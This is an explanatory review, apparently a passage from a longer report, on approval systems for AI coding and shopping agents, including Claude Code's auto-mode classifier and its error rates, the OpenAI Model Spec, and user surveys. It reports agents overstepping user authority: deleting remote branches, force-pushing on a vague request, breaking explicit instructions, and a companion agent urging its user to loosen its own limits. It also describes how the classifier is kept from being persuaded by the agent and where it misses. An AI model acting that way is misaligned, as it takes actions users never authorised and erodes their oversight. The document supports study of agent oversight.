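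UpGuard explains that after several similar approvals, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover the next variation. A person who accepts after running one harmless script may end up allowing every script. Permission for `find` is even easier to grant by mistake, because the name suggests that it only looks for things. Some over-permissioning therefore results from the software's suggestions, and a count of settings files cannot distinguish it from a deliberate decision to trust the agent.

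The near absence of deny rules also does not necessarily mean that users set few limits. Some of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved actions wholesale but kept certain tools, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. They might have done this by keeping a password out of the agent's reach, which would not appear in the settings file. Users in manual mode can also rely on being asked about anything they have not allowed, instead of writing deny rules. They lose that protection if they switch to bypass mode, where a deny rule is one of the few limits left.

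### The change of default

Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026. From 14 August, Pro, Max and Team users who had never set a default mode got a notice, and their new sessions started with the classifier. Those who had chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch, and those with a pinned default saw no change. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. The October extension to most Claude apps covered the same three plans.

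Anthropic presents auto mode as an alternative to switching off all checks, but the new default applied less directly to users who had done so than to everyone else. The users who were moved automatically had mostly been answering prompts, and auto mode removed most of those prompts. Users who had made bypass mode their default, for whom auto mode would have added a check, had to agree to the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an instruction typed when starting a terminal session also takes precedence over the settings file, so anyone who routinely starts Claude Code with the bypass instruction would have carried on without a classifier.

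Anthropic's announcement and its October update do not report how many people switched back to manual approval. Even a low number would be hard to interpret, because auto mode would be kept both by people who liked it and by people who dismissed the notice or did not know they could change the setting. Most of the phone users in Prange and colleagues' study opened their permission manager less than once a month. A useful count would include only people who had used both modes for some time, and would show whether they changed modes before riskier work.

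The change also makes later records harder to compare with the February figures. Before August, a session without prompts usually meant that the user had turned them off, but now the user may simply have kept the default setting. Cursor, by contrast, made automatic review the default only for new users, and Amazon left it off by default in Kiro. Usage rates across these products will therefore reflect their defaults as much as their users' wishes.

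Automatic review greatly reduces how often agents interrupt people. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often in that mode. In Cursor, about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak compare this with the roughly 40% of actions previously blocked for some business customers, but the comparison does not show how much interruptions fell, because one figure is a share of chats and the other a share of actions.

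### Harm in flagged sessions

Fewer prompts would be a clear improvement if they did not lead to more harm. Anthropic tried to check whether they did, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, rated 7 for severity.

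Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode had a lower rate at every level of severity it tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the safety system may not flag the two kinds equally often. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and seven of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious unintended harm. Auto mode has the higher rate of harm across all sessions whenever the system flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's article does not give the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so readers cannot check whether this is the case or how much of the gap could be due to chance.

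The people in the two groups may also have differed, because auto mode was still a preview in May and June and its users had chosen it. They may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. Keeping manual approval for riskier work would make it look worse even if people used it sensibly. If auto mode sessions involved more work, however, a comparison per session would be unfair to auto mode. A broad allow rule may also have let some of the harmful actions in manual sessions run without a prompt, so the user never had a chance to refuse them.

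The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm, though it gives no sign that auto mode causes more. It also leaves out sessions in bypass mode. For the quarter of sessions that began in that mode, a classifier only has to be better than no review at all.

### Records that vendors control

Most of these figures come from companies that sell the work agents do, and so benefit when agents stop less often. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long tasks running, and reports that business users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may already have been more productive. The Next Web raises the same concern about relying on company figures in the Codex study, where every statistic comes from OpenAI. Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well auto mode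 resists malicious instructions.

Vendors' counts can be accurate even when the vendors have a commercial interest. Anthropic and Amazon reported nearly identical approval rates for different products, and UpGuard's files confirm that broad allow rules are common. The bigger risk is that commercial interest affects what the vendors publish and how they explain it. The claim that "users are clicking through reflexively" is an interpretation of the approval rate, and it supports the feature that both companies were launching.

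Public logs give outsiders a partial record of whether agents stay within users' instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 public sessions, including several thousand from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. The method detects only objections that developers typed, so it misses cases where a developer undid the agent's change without comment or never noticed it.

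Vendors could get much better evidence by randomizing their own launches. A company about to change a default could give the new setting to a random half of its users a month early, then compare how often each half suffered serious harm, interrupted the agent or changed the setting. Apart from the setting, the two groups would differ only by chance, so the comparison would avoid the selection problem that affects both the curves by experience and the comparison of flagged sessions.

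## Tests of models that judge what the user has authorised

In many Claude Code sessions, a model now makes decisions that users used to make, based on instructions that can be as incomplete as "clean up my inbox". The agent decides whether to go ahead, ask or hold back, and a second model, an approval classifier, may then decide whether to allow the action. Developers publish written rules for the agent's decision and, less often, error rates for the classifier's.

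### What developers tell their models about scope

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the "chain of command", which settles conflicts between instructions. Under this chain, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct an application within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

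*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Model Spec with the previous version. A model should follow the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should cover the possible meanings where it can, and ask or offer a safer alternative where necessary. It should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. It may not get around a restriction by acting indirectly or delegating the forbidden step.

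Covering several meanings of an ambiguous request works better for answers than for actions. A reply can address two senses of "old newsletters", but an agent cannot both delete a message and keep it. Archiving the message or asking the user would be safer.

The passage that matters most for permissions says that a model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Horvitz's cost rule does not distinguish between predicted and actual decisions.

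The revision also makes control of side effects a "user-level" principle, which means a user can explicitly override it. The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. Mowshowitz regrets the change.

All of this describes intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. One such case is deciding whether a landlord's two-year-old letter counts as clutter.

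Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. A model trained with that emphasis may cope better with unforeseen situations, but users have fewer specific rules to hold it to. Anthropic's instructions to the classifier in Claude Code are much more specific than the constitution about what counts as permission.

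### Whether agents stop to ask

In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of several thousand test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). A run usually contains many actions, so the rate per action would be much lower. In runs of 50 actions, for example, a 0.4% chance of overstepping at each action would produce about the same figure.

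The measurement counts how often an agent oversteps but not how often it asks the user a question. An agent could get a low score by asking whenever it was in doubt or by refusing everything doubtful without asking, and users would have very different experiences with the two. A good test of asking would include clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, and would also count unnecessary questions. Usage records cannot replace such a test, because they don't show which requests were ambiguous, and the two sets of Claude Code records differ on how often Claude Code asks.

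The product can also change how readily an agent asks questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or stored instructions rely on them. A user who wants questions can ask for them in the request. Otherwise the agent may guess where it would have asked in another mode, leaving the classifier to catch any bad guesses.

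### How Claude Code's classifier reaches a decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Fixed rules apply first. Reading and searching, which change nothing, and actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule all run without review. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier. Such rules are common in the usage records, so this affects many users.

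Routine edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Developers can review them afterwards with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

The remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no without reasoning and tends to block. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning step by step, to let through actions that were flagged by mistake. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After a mistaken block, the agent therefore usually has to try only once more, and the user does not have to answer a prompt.

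The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow an action, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back, the classifier missed more actions that went too far. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, evidently because it lacked information contained in the users' messages.

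Because of this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

### "Clean up old branches"

The classifier's central rule is that the user's request determines what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives an example from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code that can be stored on the developer's own computer or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

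The user had authorised some kind of clean-up, but the agent had chosen the server, the pattern and the deletion. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Under the rule, the classifier should block the command, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The same reasoning applies to the case where the user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared system, which could have belonged to somebody else.

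If the classifier applied this rule to every action, the agent would get very little done, because it chooses most of its own commands. Anthropic avoids this problem by having the classifier compare the action with a list of blocked categories, then with a list of exceptions, and then consider what the user intended. Missing permission therefore seems to matter mainly when an action falls into a blocked category. Actions that are generally harmless but unwelcome to a particular user can still get through unless that user has mentioned them.

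Users can add such limits in conversation. Anthropic says that in the current version, a limit such as "wait until I review before deploying" stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. This removes one way a conditional limit could fail, but the user now has to remember to lift it.

The user's permission can also be misread when one agent gives part of a task to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still distinguish what the user asked for from what the agent came up with.

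### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions that had gone too far. Employees had refused some of the 52 at the time, and others were discovered afterwards. A third test used 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
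|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% corresponds to about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The test also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognise.

In about three-fifths of the misses, the slower check cleared an action that the fast filter had correctly flagged. But it also prevented about eight wrong blocks per 100 ordinary actions. Whether the slower check is worth using depends on how often agents overreach and how much harm they do. If one action in 1,000 goes too far, the check is worthwhile as long as missing such an action is less than about 780 times as bad as wrongly blocking an ordinary one. Since a wrong block usually means a single retry, many mistakes would meet that condition, but deleting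 a company's live database would not.

Even if a classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. At the same rate of one overreaching action in 1,000, it would correctly block about eight of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A user who reviews these blocks may reasonably learn to distrust the classifier and then approve an action it was right to block.

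In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

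This error matters more than its frequency suggests because it undermines the rule meant to protect the user. "Clean up" in a request for a pull request is hardly more specific than "clean up old branches", yet the classifier treated it as permission for a destructive step. People make the same mistake, but the person who gave the instruction at least knows what they meant by it.

The current documentation is much stricter about consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. Some blocks cannot be cleared by any approval in the conversation.

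The March figures come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and the list of blocked actions has grown well beyond the original twenty or so rules. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in the later experiment, but those commands were plainly dangerous, so the drop from 17% doesn't show that it has become better at judging consent.

### Asking when the reviewer is unsure

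Besides "allow", "ask" and "deny", Amazon's Kiro has a fourth option, "evaluate", which sends an action to a model for review. When the user turns on automatic approval, Kiro evaluates every action that the user's own rules do not cover. The reviewing model can refer uncertain cases to the user, whereas Claude Code's classifier can only allow or block an action. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user, who can approve a retry, but permission prompts return only after repeated blocks.

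Giri and Raina report on a week of use inside Amazon. Existing rules settled about 70% of actions, and the model reviewed the other 30%. It handled about 97% of those without asking anyone, sent about 2% to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. That is about six questions per 1,000 actions, few enough that a user might read them.

Like the approval rates in the usage records, these shares do not measure whether the decisions were right. The "evaluate" option helps only when the reviewer detects its own uncertainty. The typical miss in Claude Code suggests that it often may not, because a model that takes "clean up the PR" as consent has no reason to check further.

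Anthropic's two stages sometimes disagree, which may be a sign that the judgement is uncertain. If Claude Code asked the user whenever the slower check cleared something that the fast filter had flagged, it would ask about roughly five of the nine missed actions, but also about 81 of every 1,000 ordinary actions. That is more than ten times as many questions as Kiro's users got. At that rate, the habituation experiments give little reason to expect users to answer carefully.

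### Predicting a person's answers

Wu and colleagues instead proposed a model that predicts what the user would say if the agent asked. They built it from the answers in their vignette study. A language model received a description of each participant, including age group, education and attitude to privacy, along with some of the participant's past decisions. A second method, also used in recommendation systems, predicted each participant's decisions from those of participants who had given similar answers. In the combined model, the language model also received the second method's most confident predictions as additional examples.

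| Requests the person had already answered | Predictions that matched the person's answer | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few answers made a large difference, which is encouraging for anyone designing a short setup interview. But the model with no history started from a low baseline. Participants allowed sharing in 69.3% of the test decisions, so a program that always allowed sharing would have matched their answers slightly more often. The model was still more protective, because the program would have allowed sharing every time a participant refused it.

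When Wu and colleagues counted only the model's most confident predictions, which covered 25.9% of requests, accuracy rose to 94.4%. At that rate, the model would decide about 26 of every 100 requests, with one or two mistakes, and the user would still have to answer the other 74.

The test also left out the answers that would have been hardest to automate. Wu and colleagues used only "always share" and "never share", because "ask me next time" does not give a lasting instruction. Yet more than half of all answers in the study were "ask me next time". They also dropped people who had given firm answers for fewer than five requests. The model therefore never learned to recognise decisions that people wanted to keep making themselves, and the 85.1% is weak evidence of how it would handle such decisions.

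The model's accuracy varied considerably between participants. It was right more than 90% of the time for 35.4% of them, but averaged 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It did no better than chance for one participant, who shared freely in travel and health but usually refused in finance and shopping. As in the phone studies, most errors involved people who drew fine distinctions.

The model was also least accurate on sensitive data. It judged every request for hobbies correctly, but only 59.1% of requests for payment details. Most of its payment errors were overly cautious refusals, and it refused 87.5% of the payment requests that people would have allowed. These refusals protect the user's data but would make the agent nearly useless for shopping.

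### Whether predictions copy over-permissioning

Wu and colleagues scored each prediction against the participant's own answer rather than against what the task needed. A model with a perfect score would therefore reproduce all of a person's mistakes, and the vignette findings suggest there would be many. If someone shared their workspace name with every tool that requested it, the model would learn to keep sharing it, whereas a prompt would at least give the person another chance to question the request.

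Learning from similar users could also lead someone who had never shared too much to start doing so, because people with similar answers did. Wu and colleagues found that the language model tended to follow the second method's recommendations even when they were wrong.

How often this would happen is unclear. Wu and colleagues say that, after their first two analyses, they considered only data that the tasks needed. If that also applies to the prediction model, they never tested the model on the requests where over-permissioning occurs. A useful test would add unneeded data to new requests and count how often the model shared it, with separate counts for people who knew the data was unnecessary and people who had misunderstood the task.

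A system could avoid some of the copying by checking separately whether the task needs the data and whether the person would mind sharing it. It could answer the first question from a list of what each tool requires and the second from the person's history. The agent would share data only if the task needed it and the person had no objection, so past choices could lead it to withhold data the task needs but not to share data the task doesn't need. This would work for a booking form with known fields, but it would be harder for an open-ended task in which nobody can list the necessary data beforehand.

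### Whether delegated approval is still user control

People routinely control work without approving each step. Someone who tells a human assistant to handle the mail is still in charge if the assistant follows instructions and the person can change them. A Claude Code user can state boundaries, write rules that override the classifier, review the actions it blocked and return to manual approval. Manual approval may offer less control than it appears to, since testers let through most of the dangerous commands they saw.

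Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while finding workarounds that exceed its authority. When the task changes in an important way, the surrounding system, rather than the agent, should decide whether the new action is permitted, because the agent is geared towards finishing it. A separate classifier can make that decision without the fatigue that users may develop after approving dozens of prompts.

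One objection is that users decide much less than this suggests. Anthropic wrote the fixed instructions that tell the classifier how to interpret a request, and users can adjust only the parts about trusted services, blocked categories and exceptions. Few users will read these instructions. Users are also less likely to notice when the classifier wrongly allows an action than when it wrongly blocks one, because Claude Code lists only the actions it blocked. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" has not chosen to let the agent decide whether to overwrite shared history, but if the classifier allows the overwrite, the user sees no prompt and may not realise there was a decision to make.

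Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. That is a fair assessment of safety, but not necessarily of control, because a classifier could prevent more harm than its user would and still make decisions that the user wanted to make.

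The condolence letter from the discussion of Horvitz's rule shows how safety, predicted agreement and actual permission differ. Sending the letter is safe, so a reviewer like Kiro's could let it through. A model like Wu and colleagues' could correctly predict that the user would agree. But the user wanted to make the decision personally, and only a reviewer that checks for actual permission would leave it to them. Under OpenAI's Spec, too, models should not treat a predicted decision as one already made. Delegated approval is therefore closest to user control when the user's own words establish permission, and furthest from it when the model assumes consent, as Claude Code's classifier did in its typical misses.

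After each session, software could list the riskier actions that the classifier allowed, each beside the message it treated as permission. A user who saw "clean up the PR" next to a force-push could correct that interpretation before the agent relied on it again.

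## Surveys and interviews on what people want and think they have allowed

A log of an agent's actions doesn't record what its user wanted or what they thought the settings allowed, so researchers have to ask people. If an agent overwrites a project's shared history after a request to "clean up the PR", its user may have wanted it to ask first, or may have thought the settings required it to. People can also know what they want and still misunderstand their settings. For example, someone who wants to approve every purchase may think that "always allow" on a shop's website covers only searching.

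### What workers would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations between January and May 2025 for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own occupations, such as a credit analyst's assessment of the risk in a loan. Before rating a task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job.

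In one question, workers rated how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. But 3 meant "moderately", so workers also wanted some automation of many tasks that averaged just below 3. Strong views were less common, with 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

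These averages show how tasks differ but not how much workers agree about each one. A task averages 3 if everyone answers "moderately", but also if half the workers answer "not at all" and the other half "entirely", in which case a moderate default would suit none of them.

The survey's other main question used a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors mostly chose H5. Workers chose more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary for 47.5% of tasks, the same amount for 26.9%, and less for the remaining quarter.

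Shao and colleagues call these the levels that workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wants to hand over a weekly report might still choose H4 because they expect the agent to get the figures wrong. That reason weakens as agents improve, and they have improved a great deal since early 2025. A worker who chose H4 because they want to make the decisions themselves has no such reason to change their answer.

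Neither question covers what an agent may do without permission. An agent could write the entire report, as the worker wished, and still need permission to email it to a client.

### Everyday tasks and the wish to approve

Wheeler and colleagues asked almost the same question about automation in a survey that covered everyday life as well as work. In 15.0% of answers, people wanted AI to do "the entire amount" of the task, and in 16.0% they wanted it to do none. Communication had the highest share for full automation (25.3%), followed by travel (21.1%). People were divided on personal finance, with 17.0% of answers for full automation and 18.7% for none, both above the overall figures.

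People who wanted at least some automation then described in their own words how the AI should do the task. They asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself in 48.0% of the usable answers, and explicitly kept the right to review, approve or make the final decision in only 8.8%. One of the people who kept that right wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

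Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person stays involved or has the final say. The 8.8% figure offers limited support for this, though people may not have mentioned approval because they took it for granted.

Far more people choose approval when a survey offers it as an option. The trade magazine Chain Store Age reports on two polls by Radial, a logistics company, in which 53% of consumers would require approval before an AI assistant made any purchase. Purchases are riskier than many of Wheeler and colleagues' tasks, so the question format may explain only part of the difference. Wording also seems to affect Radial's own results, because a smaller share, 34%, said they would let an assistant act only if they approved each action, which sounds like much the same condition. Some respondents may have chosen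 another option instead, such as letting AI only make suggestions (23%).

### From 4% to 69% on buying without approval

The results of other surveys about shopping agents vary even more. The table draws on Gartner (2026) and on polls by Ipsos (reported by Practical Ecommerce), the marketing agency Croud (reported by ConsumerAffairs, 2026), and Accenture and Visa (both reported by Chain Store Age).

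| What people would accept | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| An agent chooses and buys a product without approval | 4% of Gen X, 27% of Gen Z | Ipsos |
| An agent shops alone and completes the purchase | 9% | Accenture |
| AI makes the purchase decision, in the most favourable product categories | 11% | Gartner |
| AI spends money autonomously, without limits | 27% | Visa |
| An agent makes the final choice within set limits, and the person then pays | 32% | Accenture |
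| AI completes a purchase | 38% | Visa |
| AI buys something without approval of that transaction | 69% | Croud |

Croud's 69% and Gartner's 11% could both be accurate. Croud counted people who would let AI buy at least something, and those people trusted it most with routine purchases. Someone who would let an agent reorder their usual detergent is in the 69% but may not be in the 11%, because they chose the detergent themselves. A permission to "buy household supplies" would cover both reordering and choosing a new product, which this person may want to keep separate.

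Some people who are willing to let an AI agent buy things for them still want to approve every purchase. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 42% said they were likely to let AI buy things for them. Of those, 28% would want to approve a purchase of any amount, according to EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*. They make up about 12% of the whole sample.

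What people allow also depends on the stakes. Retail Dive reports on a survey by the marketing firm RTB House in which 42% of US millennials said they would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the item within seven days. About a third would without the right to return it. This is better evidence than a comparison between polls because the sample and the budget stayed the same. It also fits Horvitz's cost rule, since being able to return an item makes a mistaken purchase less harmful.

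Ipsos' *How Americans feel about AI shopping agents* reports that most Americans want the final say over transactions and would restrict agents to small purchases or brands they had approved. In the Accenture poll, 31% said that one successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, if they also had protections such as an instant override. This gives some support to setting up an agent's autonomy in stages, though people were predicting their own reactions.

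### Wanting the result but refusing the access

Survey respondents answer questions about access more cautiously than questions about results. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. In the poll, 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had requested. Visa (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but fewer than 40% would give it their saved payment details.

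The same pattern may hold for messages. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted full automation most often for communication, but in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9% of software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The surveys covered different groups, so they do not show that the same people hold both views. If some do, a setup interview that asked only which tasks to hand over would grant access they would refuse, and one that asked only about access would block tasks they want done.

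### Stated wishes and actual choices

In the Radial polls, 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done so. Some who said they were open to it may have exaggerated their interest, and others may never have had the chance. The polls cannot separate these two groups, so they are a poor basis for predicting which settings people will choose. They are more useful for finding the conditions under which people say yes.

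A fair test of what people say they want requires the same people to make real choices about the same actions. Yan's experiment comes closest, but the decisions in it were simulated. Participants' answers did not always match their later decisions.

People also describe their own habits differently depending on the question. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve requests out of fatigue or to meet a deadline.

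The samples lean towards people who already use AI. Wheeler and colleagues accepted only people with experience of AI, and 61.9% of their respondents had a positive attitude to it. The practitioners all used agents and had volunteered, partly through online communities about agents. People who avoid agents would probably want tighter limits, but will also have fewer occasions to set any. Many of the consumer polls come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. SEON benefits if people worry about fraud, and Visa benefits if people let agents pay for things.

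### What phone users thought a permission covered

The most detailed test of users' understanding is an old one, of Android app permissions. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and users could only accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop. Without mentioning permissions, they asked the interviewees to install a coupon app on their own phones and then describe the last screen. Of the 24 people they could classify, four had looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but had not looked, and ten did not know that the screen listed any. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app, almost the same share as in the interviews.

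Online respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. At least one correct option appeared in 53% of answers. Many people had roughly the right idea but were wrong about how much the permission allowed.

Respondents both overestimated and underestimated what permissions allowed. Of those asked about permission to read text messages, 38.5% thought it also covered email. Only 37% of those asked about the camera permission realised that an app could take pictures at any time. Permission to call phone numbers appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card, nearly as many as knew that it let the app make calls (35%). Felt and colleagues had to correct their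 own answer to the camera question after discovering that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission.

People who had owned an Android phone for longer did no better, so ordinary use had apparently not taught them what the permissions meant. Android has since changed how it asks for permission, and today's users may know more. But agent settings have headings, such as "low-risk actions", that are much like the one that misled people about phone calls.

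Conditional rules can also be unclear about when they apply. The home-automation rule "if I am at home and it is after six, turn on the heating" could turn the heating on only at six, or also when the user arrives at nine, and it does not specify what happens when they leave. A mail rule such as "if a newsletter is a year old, archive it" might apply once, to newsletters that are already old, or every day from then on. A user who meant a single clean-up would see the right result on the first day and have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

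### What agent users think they have allowed

*Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Follow-up questions in the interviews may have exposed gaps that a tick-box did not. In the survey, 62.6% also said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

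Some interviewees told stories about how far a permission reached. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Its permission covered those changes, though the interviewee had not asked for them.

Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A person who clicks "deny" may mean "don't run this command" or "don't solve the problem this way at all", but the button is the same for both.

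"Read-only" may be misleading in a different way. Almost all the practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Read-only access to a mailbox stops an agent from deleting payslips, but not from reading them. If people think of permissions mainly in terms of damage, the label will falsely reassure them about privacy.

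Even a careful user may not be able to tell what a control covers. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about coding agents. In 17, a control existed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan chose well-documented cases, so the count does not show how common the problem is.

None of these studies asked people directly what "always allow" covers or when it expires. Felt and colleagues' method would suit this question. Researchers could show people the button on a prompt to archive one message, then ask whether it would also let the agent archive other messages, delete them, act in another account or keep archiving messages next month. Comparing the answers with what the software allows would show whether people who click the button have agreed to its actual scope.

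### Setting limits together with the agent

Most of these researchers assume that a person decides on limits alone and then applies them to an agent. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women whose limits came about differently. The women had built or modified AI companions with long-term memory, tools and timers that woke the agent while they were away. Nine described their agent as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience before they began.

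One participant deleted much of her agent's standing instructions at its "strong suggestion", after it objected that they were too controlling. Seeing how other users set up their companions also influenced her. She still kept the right to intervene when the agent made mistakes with its tools or memory. Another participant said she might reconsider her refusal to give her agent a camera if it strongly requested one.

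Like the specialists in the causal inference trial, a user in this position can keep full formal authority and still let the agent influence how she uses it. An agent's advice about its own limits deserves more suspicion because those limits exist partly to guard against its mistakes. The agent may have been right that the instructions were too restrictive, but it is impossible to tell from the interview.

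These women gave their agents more freedom but also restricted or corrected them. One let her agent act freely when ordering takeaway food but required confirmation at the end. Another let hers write what it liked until it disclosed her occupation in a forum post, then told it to delete and revise the post. A third restricted hers to read-only access after it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. The last two women intervened only after the harm had occurred.

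Feng, Xiao and Shen also examined the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects, without running them, and found that the projects handle a user's refusal very differently. In one companion, declining a game only makes the agent wait longer before the next invitation. One assistant's code makes similar suggestions less frequent, but only if a model first classifies the user's reply as a refusal. Another assistant only has an instruction not to repeat the offer. The user cannot tell from the conversation which of these applies, or whether a refusal will last an hour or indefinitely.

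The interviewees are an unusual group, all from one social media platform, and the researchers did not independently check the settings they described. The interviews cannot show how often an agent influences its own limits, but they do show that people sometimes have reasons other than fatigue or carelessness not to watch an agent. One woman connected an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, which she regarded as part of the agent's own life. She could still disconnect the tool, but unless she reads the letters, she will learn of a problem only if the agent or a pen pal tells her.

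## Incidents in which a stated limit did not hold

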